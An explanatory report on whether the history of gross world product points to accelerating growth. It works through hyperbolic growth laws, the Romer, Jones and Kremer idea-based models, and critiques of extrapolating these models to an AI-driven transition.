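# Does the history of economic growth point to a faster transition ahead? Endogenous growth models and the objections to extrapolating from them

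## What it means for growth to accelerate

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that people produce. The usual measure for the whole world is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in a year. For most of human history, GWP grew too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice. Its growth rate rose over thousands of years, jumped around the industrial revolution, and has been fairly steady for about the last century. Some economists explain the long acceleration by a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. If they are right, machines that could do human work, including research, might restart the loop. Critics reply that the ancient data are too poor to support this conclusion, or that whatever drove the acceleration has stopped.

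### The pattern in round figures

Growth rates over such long spans are easier to grasp as doubling times. Divide 70 by the annual percentage rate and the answer is roughly the number of years that output takes to double: 700 years at 0.1 percent, 70 at 1 percent, 23 at 3 percent. (The 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.693.)

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts gross world product at 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BCE and about 74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. That is a 46,000-fold increase, or between fifteen and sixteen doublings. Evenly spaced, each doubling would have taken nearly 800 years, but the most recent took nineteen, from 2000 to 2019. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) gives a doubling time of around 3,000 years for the economy of ten thousand years ago. Doublings still took hundreds of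 years until about 1700. Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year. The latest International Monetary Fund figures are similar, at 3.5 percent for 2025 and a forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 (*AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

Most of the early growth was population growth. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, gives typical population growth rates of about zero for foragers, 0.1 percent a year for farming societies and 1 percent a year since industrialisation. Newberry also finds all the long-run population estimates surprisingly poor, so the early figures are reliable for little more than orders of magnitude.

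The steady growth of the last century is clearest in income per person in the richest countries. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the essay, reports that US income per person has risen by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, doubling about every 41 years. Growth in the world total is less steady because it combines population growth, progress at the technological frontier and catching-up by poorer countries. Davidson notes that catching-up raised the growth rate of GWP between 1900 and 1960, while income per person at the frontier grew at its usual pace.

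In this argument, growth accelerates when the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Economists call this superexponential growth. An economy that grows by 3 percent every year adds more dollars each year than the year before, but its growth is only exponential because its doubling time stays the same.

### Inputs, technology and people

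An economy produces output from inputs such as workers, skills, land, and capital, which means machines and buildings. Suppose a country has 10 percent more of every input than it had a decade ago and produces 15 percent more. The extra inputs account for a 10 percent rise. The rest, about 4.5 percent, is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. Economists usually use TFP as a proxy for the level of technology, meaning know-how rather than gadgets, but because it is calculated as a remainder, it also includes anything else the input figures miss.

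Doubling an economy's ordinary inputs, by building a second copy of every factory and farm and staffing them with equally skilled workers, should double its output. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The ideas behind technology don't have to be duplicated, because two farmers can use the idea of a plough at the same time even though they can't both use the same plough. If technology improves while the ordinary inputs double, output more than doubles, and the economy as a whole has increasing returns.

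In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and an output of 1. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each. The economy then has twice the labour, capital and skills, and technology makes them twice as productive, so output rises to 4. There is now four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units and goes from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Another generation takes it to 1,764. If technology stays at its starting level, output instead goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is plain exponential growth.

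The example treats labour as an accumulable input, one whose stock grows when output grows. For a rich country today that looks odd. For a poor farming society it is about right. A better harvest there let more children survive, and the population grew until land per person was scarce enough to push incomes back down to subsistence. This is the Malthusian condition, after the English economist Thomas Malthus: extra output turns into extra people and leaves living standards about where they were. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates Roodman uses, put average world income at 467 dollars a year in 1 CE, 453 in 1000 and 566 in 1500. Fifteen centuries of improvement in farming, shipping and metalwork left the average person about a fifth better off. (The link from output to people broke later, when families in richer societies began to have fewer children.)

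### A growth rate that depends on size

A very simple equation can express the idea that bigger economies grow faster:

$$\text{growth rate} = s \times Y^{B}$$

Here Y is output, s is a constant that depends on the units, and the exponent B is the scale effect. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used this form to model world population, and Roodman uses it as the core of a model of GWP. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power B, so B determines what kind of growth the economy has.

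When B = 0, the multiplier is 1, so the growth rate does not depend on the economy's size and growth is exponential. When B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with output, but less than proportionally. At B = 0.5, for instance, output has to quadruple for the growth rate to double. When B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. A negative B would mean that growth slows as the economy gets larger. In Roodman's little economy, B is exactly 0.5 if reinvestment is continuous instead of happening once a generation, because the growth rate then rises with the square root of output.

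The round figures above give a rough estimate of B. If output rose 46,000-fold while the doubling time fell from 3,000 years to 23, the growth rate rose about 130-fold, which implies a B of a little under one half. This estimate uses only two points, so it doesn't show what path growth took between them.

Any B above zero has a strange consequence. The equation says how fast Y changes: by s times Y to the power 1 + B each year. Now follow the quantity $Y^{-B}$, which shrinks as output grows. A line of calculus shows that it falls by the same amount, sB, every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, and when $Y^{-B}$ is zero, Y is infinite. Starting from output $Y_0$, the wait is

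$$\frac{Y_0^{-B}}{sB} = \frac{1}{B \times \text{current growth rate}}$$

The two sides are equal because the current growth rate is s times $Y_0^{B}$. This is called hyperbolic growth, after the shape of the curve. At B = 1, output equals a constant divided by the time left, which is a simple hyperbola. At B = 0.5, it equals a constant divided by the square of the time left, which is a quadratic hyperbola.

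*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a simple hyperbola to world population from 1 to 1973 CE and a quadratic hyperbola to world output over the same period. Both fits are very close, but they remain very close when the shapes are swapped. The simple hyperbola still accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in output. A close fit to a series that rises this steeply is therefore weak evidence for any particular value of B.

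### Sixty-one years to infinity

Roodman estimates B = 0.55 from twelve thousand years of GWP figures. With that value, the formula implies that the output of an economy growing at 3 percent a year today would become infinite in 1/(0.55 × 0.03) years, or about 61 years. The first doubling takes about 19 years, not much less than the 23 years it would take at a constant 3 percent. But each later doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the one before, since 2 to the power −0.55 is about 0.68.

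| Output, as a multiple of today's | Years this doubling takes | Years from today | Growth rate on arrival | Years from today at a constant 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.2 | 19 | 4.4% | 23 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 32 | 6.4% | 46 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 41 | 9.4% | 69 |
| 16 | 6.1 | 47 | 13.8% | 92 |
| 32 | 4.2 | 52 | 20.2% | 116 |
| 64 | 2.9 | 54 | 29.6% | 139 |

The column of doubling times has infinitely many entries, but they add up to only 61 years, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never adds up to more than one. Output would therefore become infinite after 61 years, whereas at a constant 3 percent growth rate it would double every 23 years and remain finite at every date.

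In the last row of the table, the economy has almost reached what Davidson calls explosive growth, a rise in GWP of 30 percent a year, ten times the recent rate. Growth would reach that rate about six years before output becomes infinite. For most of the 61 years, the hyperbolic economy is just growing fast, and for the first decade or so it would be hard to tell from an exponential one. The wait is much longer if B is small. At B = 0.01 and 3 percent growth, it is more than 3,300 years, so the claim that B is above zero has little practical meaning without an estimate of its size.

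Superexponential growth does not always reach infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a counterexample in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of output. Each doubling of output then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under the law above it multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. The doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and because that series has no finite sum, output remains finite at every date even though it eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord also shows that if each turn of a feedback loop takes some minimum time, output cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains from each turn. Roodman's sequence of 1, 4, 36 and 1,764 moves one generation at a time, so it becomes very large but is still finite after any number of generations.

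Output growing at a constant 3 percent a year will also pass any given level eventually. Robert Solow, whose model of steady growth became the textbook standard, was bothered by the prospect of passing "any stated bound before Christmas", in a remark that Roodman quotes. But Ord doubts that anyone who works with models that reach infinity at a finite date expects output to become infinite. Something that the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit or a delay, will slow growth first, much as crowding ends the exponential growth of bacteria in a dish. World output has already fallen short of some fitted curves. For example, the simple hyperbola in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* goes to infinity in 1987. To use a hyperbolic model, we need to know how far up the curve it stays accurate, which we can't learn from the equation itself.

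### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about whether growth will speed up again are often arguing about different things.

It is uncertain whether past growth was superexponential. There is little doubt that the world economy grows far faster now than it did ten thousand years ago, but the growth law also requires the rate to have risen with output the whole way. Davidson accepts that the data are uncertain enough for growth to have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. In that case, history might consist of a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate, and abrupt changes between them.

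Even if the smooth curve is right, we still wouldn't know why growth sped up, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves. Davidson thinks the feedback between people and ideas played an important part, but says that most papers on long-run growth describe a single structural change around the industrial revolution. In a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, for example, technology eventually becomes good enough for firms to switch to methods that need much less land, and growth rises to a higher rate. A change of that sort can happen once and never again, so it gives much less reason to expect another acceleration than a feedback does.

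The past growth curve is least helpful for judging whether the cause of the acceleration still operates. In the forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson points out that the most plausible models of idea-driven growth can explain both the acceleration and its later absence. When extra output leads to a larger population, these models allow superexponential growth. Without that link, they need an exponentially growing population just to keep growth steady, so they give no reason to expect the growth rate to have risen since about 1880, when families in the richer countries started to get smaller. Someone can therefore believe that the feedback between output and population explains the whole acceleration and still expect no growth above 3 percent from here, unless something other than a growing population turns extra output into more ideas.

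## How growth models turn ideas into steady, fading or explosive growth

Growth theorists have built models in which extra output leads to more ideas. These models all start from the fact that using an idea doesn't use it up. The same equations can produce growth that stays steady, fades or accelerates without limit, depending mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how many of the economy's inputs grow when output grows.

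### One design, two factories

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent another's. A worker's skill, by contrast, is rival, because the worker can't be in two places at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, but copying a finished design costs next to nothing compared with creating it.

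In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has 2 trillion megabytes, apparently a slip for bytes.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the total to 4 million megabytes without any new design work. If the firm had also doubled its design time to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 million megabytes a year, so doubling every input would triple output.

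The first 10,000 hours of research yielded 20 megabytes, but the second 10,000 added only 10. Research can therefore have diminishing returns while the economy as a whole has increasing returns, because the extra factory and workers already double production and any improvement in the design adds to that.

Living standards therefore depend on the total number of ideas, not the number per person. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that a million workers need a million computers but can all use the same spreadsheet program. If a larger population finds more ideas, everyone in it can be richer.

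If the firm sold its drives for what it costs to make one more, the revenue would cover the factory and its workers' wages but not the engineers who designed the drives. In Romer's model, a patent lets the firm charge more by stopping other firms from making the drive, but other inventors can still study it and use what they learn in their own designs. A new idea therefore improves both production and later research, and growth models differ mainly in how much they assume it helps research.

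### The equation for new ideas

The idea production function gives the growth rate of technology:

$$\text{growth rate of technology} = \delta \times R^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}$$

Here R is the research effort, such as the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, while at λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. If β is above zero, a fixed team of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage each year, and the higher β is, the faster that percentage falls.

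Even when each researcher raises technology by a smaller percentage, the absolute improvement may not shrink. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes the equation in terms of the absolute amount of new technology, which depends on A to the power 1 − β. When β is between 0 and 1, researchers build on earlier work ("standing on shoulders"), so each adds more in absolute terms as technology advances, but the percentage still falls. At β = 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount whatever the level of technology. Above 1, new ideas become so much harder to find ("fishing out") that each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

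Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 from American data since 1930, well into the fished-out range. At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the amount a researcher adds to less than a quarter of what it was, and the percentage a researcher adds to about a ninth.

### Romer's constant growth

Romer set β to 0 and λ to 1, so technology's growth rate is δ times the number of researchers, weighted by their skills. A fixed team keeps technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, because its productivity rises in proportion to the ideas it has already produced.

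Romer also held the number of skilled people constant, largely because constant growth is much easier to analyse. Steady growth depends on this assumption. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, the growth rate of technology rises by 4 percent of itself each year. A growth rate of 2 percent a year would reach 4 percent after 17 years and 8 percent after 35. The acceleration would be obvious, although growth would never become infinite at a finite date.

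Romer called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model" and defended the assumption by arguing that recent history gave no evidence of diminishing opportunities for research. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the record of the industrial countries contradicted models of this kind. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had multiplied since the early 1950s, but growth had not risen. Under these models, a fivefold increase in researchers, for example, should have raised growth from 2 percent to 10 percent.

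This objection rules out combining β = 0 with a growing research effort that all goes into the same pool of ideas, but it doesn't show which assumption to drop. Jones dropped β = 0. In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young also accepted that the prediction was wrong, but he dropped the single pool of ideas instead. In his model, a larger market brings more research without faster growth because the extra research goes into a greater variety of products.

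### Growth that needs ever more research

With β above zero, the growth rate can stay constant only if the research effort rises fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. In the equation, $R^{\lambda}$ has to grow at the same rate as $A^{\beta}$. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort and the second at β times the growth rate of technology, so

$$\text{long-run growth of technology} = \frac{\lambda \times \text{growth of research effort}}{\beta}$$

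Economists call a model with this property semi-endogenous. Research inside the model drives progress, but lasting growth needs a research effort that keeps growing.

If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3 percent a year, and doubles every 54 years. Over those 54 years, research effort rises by a factor of 2 to the power 3.1, or about 8.6, which is exactly the increase needed for the next doubling to take 54 years as well.

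Growth tends towards this rate. If technology grows faster than 1.3 percent a year, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort increases, so growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth picks up. Suppose a government doubles the number of researchers overnight, and their number then keeps growing by 4 percent a year. Technology growth jumps from 1.3 to 2.6 percent, but falls to 1.7 percent after 17 years and 1.4 percent after 50. Technology ends up about 25 percent better than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to what it was before. In Romer's model, the growth rate would have stayed doubled.

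If the research effort stops growing, growth fades. A rate of 1.3 percent halves in 25 years and is down to about 0.26 percent after a century. Technology still increases without limit, but its next doubling takes 189 years and the one after that more than 1,600. At β = 1, a constant research effort would add the same amount to technology every year, which Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, calls arithmetic growth. The percentage rate also falls towards zero in that case.

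A country can expand its research effort for a while by moving more people into research, but the share of the population that does research can't exceed 100%. In the long run, research effort can grow only as fast as the population, unless researchers keep getting better or something other than people does the research. If neither happens, long-run growth in income per person is proportional to population growth. William Nordhaus, who derived this in 1969, called it a "peculiar result".

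With population growth of 1 percent a year, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the model also implies that technology grows by only 0.3 percent a year, far below the American record. In his 2021 review, Jones therefore attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from rising education, less waste of talent and a growing share of people in research, and none of these trends can continue indefinitely. If that accounting is right, the steady growth of recent decades was above the long-run rate of the model that economists often use to explain it.

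### When output pays for the research

So far, the modeler has chosen the growth rate of research effort. Suppose instead that a constant fraction of output goes into research. The rest of the reinvested output goes into rival inputs: machines, buildings, skills and, as in a poor farming society, people.

β needs a small adjustment because the research input is now goods rather than researchers' time. Researchers' wages have risen, so spending on research has grown faster than the amount of research time it buys. Roodman redid Bloom and colleagues' estimate on this basis and got β = 4.0 instead of 3.1. With either value, ideas quickly get harder to find.

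Let X stand for all the rival inputs together, and leave out land for the moment. Output is technology times inputs:

$$Y = A \times X$$

If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output in these inputs, they grow at the rate sY/X, which is just sA. When technology doubles, each unit of input produces twice as much, so the stock of inputs expands at twice the percentage rate. (Wear and tear complicates this, but it matters less and less as growth speeds up.)

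For technology to keep pace, its growth rate must also double each time its level doubles. At β = 4, offsetting the harder problems takes 2⁴ = 16 times the research effort, and doubling the growth rate as well raises this to 32 times. Since research takes a fixed share of output, output must also rise 32-fold, which it does because the other inputs are growing too.

The growth rate therefore doubles with every 32-fold increase in output. In terms of the growth law introduced earlier, the scale effect B is 1/5, since 32 to the power 1/5 is 2. More generally, with λ = 1, the economy approaches a path on which

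$$B = \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

This is above zero however large β is, so diminishing returns to research slow the acceleration but don't prevent it. Starting from growth of 3 percent a year, an economy on this path would reach infinite output in about 167 years at B = 0.2, compared with 61 years at Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55.

The gap between 0.2 and 0.55 makes it hard to describe all of history with one equation. In this simple model, a B of 0.55 requires a β of about 0.8, and Roodman's approximate conversion gives nearly the same figure. The long record therefore implies that ideas got harder to find only slowly, while the American data since 1930 imply that they get harder very quickly. Research may have been different in the past, or the estimates may measure different things. Even if we accept the direction of growth these equations predict, it would be rash to trust their dates.

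### Inputs that output can't enlarge

Some inputs, such as land, stay fixed as output grows. Let f be their share in production, so that 10 percent less of them would reduce output by roughly f times 10 percent. As the other inputs grow, each unit has less of the fixed inputs to work with, and technology has to make up for this.

Constant growth then has to satisfy two requirements. For machines and other reproducible inputs to grow at a constant rate, technology must offset the crowding exactly, which means that it grows at f times the rate of output. But for technology itself to grow at a constant rate, the output that pays for research must grow β times as fast as technology. Both can hold at once only if

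$$\beta \times f = 1$$

Growth accelerates towards infinity if the product is below 1 and fades if it is above 1. The table shows the results for three economies. In the last, machines have a share of one third in production, a conventional figure for a modern economy.

| Inputs that grow with output | Fixed share f | β needed for steady growth | Result at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, skills and machines, with no land in the model | 0 | No value works | Hyperbolic, B = 0.20 |
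| People, skills and machines, with land fixed | 0.1 | Exactly 10 | Hyperbolic, B = 0.13 |
| Machines only | 2/3 | Exactly 1.5 | Growth fades |

Roodman analyses an economy like the one in the middle row, where natural resources are fixed and have a share of one tenth. It can grow explosively if β is below 10, and even the pessimistic modern estimate, 4.0, is far lower. With a fixed workforce, as in the bottom row, growth could accelerate only if β were below 1.5, and both 3.1 and 4.0 are well above that.

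### The coincidence behind steady growth

Roodman proves a more general version for any number of inputs, each of which wears out and receives its own share of output. If no input's growth is set from outside the model, constant positive growth is possible only when the parameters happen to satisfy an exact condition, which economists call a knife-edge. Typically, inputs either shrink at the rate they wear out or grow explosively.

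A standstill is no more stable. Roodman simulated two economies that both began with one unit of population and small amounts of technology, capital and skills. In one, each of the small amounts was 0.03117, and in the other 0.03107. The economy with slightly less fell into a poverty trap because its inputs wore out faster than it could replace them. The other spent a long time in near-stagnation and then exploded around 1800. (Roodman picked the starting value to get that date, so the simulation shows that a long stagnation can precede a takeoff but does not predict when one comes.)

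Like Roodman's equations, any model that can produce exponential growth has a knife-edge somewhere, according to Growiec (2010), because the assumption of exponential growth itself requires one. The paper extends a line of proofs that includes Growiec's own from 2007.

Textbook models produce steady growth by assuming that some input grows at a constant rate set outside the model. In Solow's model, the modeller chooses constant growth rates for labour and technology, and these determine the steady rate at which output eventually grows. Roodman describes this as injecting constant growth into the model. The same assumption produces steady growth in the bottom row of the table. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year for reasons unconnected with output, then at β = 4 output growth settles at 1.6 percent, or about 0.6 percent per person. Any β above 1.5 gives some steady rate, so β and f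 don't need to be delicately balanced.

When technology grows steadily from outside the model, the speed of output growth still depends heavily on the fixed share. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) derive that output grows at the growth rate of technology divided by the fixed share. With a fixed workforce, 1 percent growth in technology therefore gives 1.5 percent growth in output if the fixed share is two thirds, and 20 percent if it is 5 percent. Growth in the second case is steady but close to what Davidson calls explosive.

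Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looked at papers that project GWP to 2100 and found that most assume technology will advance at a constant exponential rate. They also take labour from outside the model, often from United Nations projections. Such forecasts may turn out to be right, but their steady growth comes from these assumptions, so they can't count as independent evidence against another acceleration.

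### How much the knife-edge proves

The semi-endogenous model has its own knife-edge assumption, that population grows exponentially. Jones defends it by arguing that people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their number. Machines and ideas don't, so population is the most natural place to assume a law of exponential growth. Jones adds that population growth is a historical fact, so economists can take it as given and ask what follows.

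This explains why twice as many people have about twice as many children, but not why the number of children per person should stay the same for centuries. In fact, that number has changed. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. The American figures aren't decisive, because Americans also use ideas from the rest of the world and Jones applies the model to that larger group. But the United Nations expects world population growth to slow too, and in a semi-endogenous model growth in income per person would slow with it. Davidson nevertheless thinks it about 75 percent likely that exponential population growth is the ultimate explanation for the recent steady growth.

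Better-educated researchers could in principle take the place of more researchers. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, skills grow exponentially, but this too requires an exact proportionality. As Jones explains, a student whose parents are twice as skilled as another student's would have to learn twice as much per hour of study. Essentially no evidence supports this. If people simply spend twenty years in education, each generation of researchers is better than untrained researchers by the same amount, so their quality stops growing.

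A more interesting reply is that markets might hold the economy on the knife-edge. Davidson discusses a model by Pietro Peretto in which research has increasing returns that would normally make growth accelerate. But higher profits attract new firms, which spread the research more thinly at just the rate that keeps growth constant, so the parameters don't have to match by luck. Davidson finds two of the model's implications hard to believe: the number of firms has to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity at a finite date. Still, a mechanism of this general kind would remove the coincidence, and the proofs don't rule one out.

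The proofs also describe eventual outcomes, which can be a long way off. In Romer's model with a constant number of researchers and initial growth of 2 percent, setting β to 0.1 instead of zero still leaves growth at about 1.7 percent after a century. Setting β to −0.1, so that ideas get slightly easier to find, raises growth to 2.5 percent after a century, and output becomes infinite only after 500 years. A century of roughly steady growth therefore requires the parameters only to be near the knife-edge. The argument is stronger against a claim that growth will stay at 2 percent for a thousand years than against a forecast for 2050.

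The largest gap is the premise that output enlarges every input. Roodman defends it on the grounds that, over thousands of years, output affects everything that goes into production. But in richer countries more output no longer leads to more people, and Davidson finds that models which keep the assumption predict faster growth since 1900 than occurred. Trammell and Korinek regard constant growth as an anomaly over a long enough period, and Roodman's mathematics helps explain why it should be rare, but we can't tell from it which inputs respond to output today. With β at 4 in both cases, a farming society whose harvests feed more people belongs in the middle row of the table. A rich country whose output buys more machines but doesn't increase its population belongs in the bottom row, where growth fades unless the workforce keeps growing for some other reason.

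## Population and invention as the engine of the long acceleration

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) modelled a farming society in which better harvests feed more people and more people find more ideas. He tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Its main prediction is that a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so a population twice as large should grow at twice the rate.

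Both halves of this loop come from earlier work. In 1960 Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors, whose discoveries everyone can use. In 1965 Ester Boserup argued that crowding forces farmers to adopt more productive methods. Ronald Lee combined Boserup's argument with Malthus's limit on population in 1988. In Lee's model, growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity in finite time. Kremer kept Lee's general approach but preferred Kuznets's explanation for invention. If need drove people to invent, they should have tried less hard as incomes rose, yet for most of history incomes and the pace of technological change rose together.

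### From land to people to ideas

Output in the model depends on technology A, the number of people p, and a fixed amount of land. If land's share in production is f, and we measure land so that its quantity is 1, then

$$Y = A \times p^{1-f}$$

Income per person is therefore A times p to the power −f. With f at one third, doubling the population without improving technology cuts income per person by about a fifth, because each person has half as much land to work.

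The simple version of the Malthusian step assumes that population adjusts to income immediately, so income stays at the subsistence level. Technology then exactly offsets crowding, so A rises in proportion to $p^{f}$. If f is one third, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, and population grows three times as fast as technology.

For invention, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of coming up with something useful, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then a constant g times p, and population grows 1/f times as fast:

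$$\text{growth rate of population} = \frac{g}{f} \times p$$

This is the growth law from the start of the report with B = 1. Because income per person is constant, output grows at the same rate as population, so B is 1 for output too.

The p in these equations is the number of people who can learn from one another, which is usually much larger than a country's population. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, as Kremer notes, but it was rich because it could use technology from many other places. Large, poor countries such as China and India look like better counterexamples, but people may invent less when they are poor. If a change in customs leads families to have more children while technology stays the same, income falls. With a land share of one third, total invention also falls if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. But over thousands of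 years, population mostly grew because technology had improved. Income stayed about the same, so a larger population still produced more ideas.

Population can't keep adjusting immediately to better technology, because there is a limit to how fast people can multiply. Once technology improves quickly enough, population falls behind and income starts to rise. In Kremer's fuller model, richer families also eventually have fewer children, so population growth stops accelerating without famine or collapse.

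### Twice the people, twice the growth

Across 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990, Kremer found that each extra billion people went with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual population growth, and that the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. The line would have been flat if technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population. It accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, and three other published population series give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. The calendar year also rises throughout the period but explains almost none of the variation, because growth rates changed little for most of the million years and then shot up.

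Kremer also estimated B from the data. The estimates range from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how much weight long periods get and whether the sample stops before population growth began to slow in the 1960s. Kremer warns that neighbouring values fit the data almost equally well.

Recent growth is so much faster than ancient growth that a few modern periods can produce most of the fit. *Population and Technology* (Birchenall, 2007) found that the evidence for hyperbolic growth is highly sensitive to leaving out modern data. Kremer addresses this sort of concern by giving longer periods more weight, which keeps the relationship statistically significant in every sample that runs past 4000 BCE. He also points to average population growth over long spans, which was less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year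 1 to 1600.

Growth rose each time, but not in proportion to population. The same population table, which is little better than guesswork for the early dates, implies an average of about 20 million people between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and about 270 million over the next sixteen centuries. Average population was therefore about thirteen times larger in the second period, but growth only doubled. Between the foraging period and the first ten thousand years of farming, growth instead rose by much more than average population, at least fiftyfold compared with about eightfold. Kremer's mechanism could still be part of the explanation, but a B of 1 does not describe the premodern record well.

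### Five regions after the ice age

The second test compares regions that were isolated from one another, so it doesn't require growth rates for ancient populations. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded land bridges and left several groups of people with almost no contact until after 1500. Kremer assumes that they started with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometre. A larger region would then have had more people, who would have found more ideas, and it would have ended up with better technology and a denser population.

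| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

In 1500, the regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars but were behind the Old World. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or polished stone tools, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. A random ordering of the four inhabited regions would match their ranking by land area one time in 24, or one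 time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Kremer also used the model to predict population densities, with less success. For the Old World to reach its actual density by 1500, each extra billion people would have to add 3.35 percentage points to annual growth. That slope gives roughly the right densities for Australia and Tasmania, but only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. The slope of 3.35 is also more than six times the regression's 0.52. With the regression's slope, the same equation would give the Old World about 3 million people in 1500 instead of 407 million.

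Part of this gap arises because hyperbolic growth is very sensitive to its starting point. If the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, and ideas could spread everywhere, the required slope falls to 0.85. Random good and bad periods, which the equation leaves out, would lower it further. So the numerical failure doesn't refute the model, and a test this sensitive can't do much to confirm it either.

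The ranking is better evidence, but odds of one in 120 only make coincidence unlikely, and another cause correlated with land area could still explain the result. Davidson, who counts the ranking in favour of the population mechanism, points out that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which alone might have delayed farming there.

Birchenall tries to remove this advantage by comparing the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa. Both cross the equator, stretch mainly from north to south, and had few species suitable for domestication. According to this preliminary paper, Africa had more people and faster population growth than the Americas up to 1500, but its technology was no more advanced and it had fewer cities. Any techniques that crossed the Sahara from Eurasia should have helped Africa, which makes the result harder to explain by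 the population mechanism.

Birchenall's evidence on earlier periods is weaker. Africans are genetically the most diverse people, which suggests that Africa had the largest population before farming, yet farming began there last. But diversity also depends on how old a population is and on past crashes in its size, and Birchenall accepts that current methods can't separate age from size. The comparison between Africa and the Americas is therefore the more serious challenge. It involves only one pair of continents, but Kremer's ranking has only five regions.

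### How much harder can ideas get?

In Kremer's simple model ideas don't get harder to find. To see what happens when they do, we can put population into the idea production function from the previous section as the research effort:

$$\text{growth rate of technology} = \delta \times p^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}$$

At subsistence income, A is still proportional to $p^{f}$, so $A^{-\beta}$ is proportional to $p^{-\beta f}$. Population grows 1/f times as fast as technology, which changes the constant but not the exponent. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to p to the power λ − βf, and

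$$B = \lambda - \beta \times f$$

A larger population speeds up invention through λ. But supporting more people requires better technology, and when β is above zero, better technology makes further progress harder. The land share, f, determines how much better the technology has to be. When f is small, a small improvement in technology supports many more people, so population grows a lot before ideas become much harder to find.

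If doubling the number of people doubles the rate of invention (λ = 1), the results are as follows.

| Diminishing returns to research (β) | B with a land share of 1/3 | B with a land share of 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.60 |

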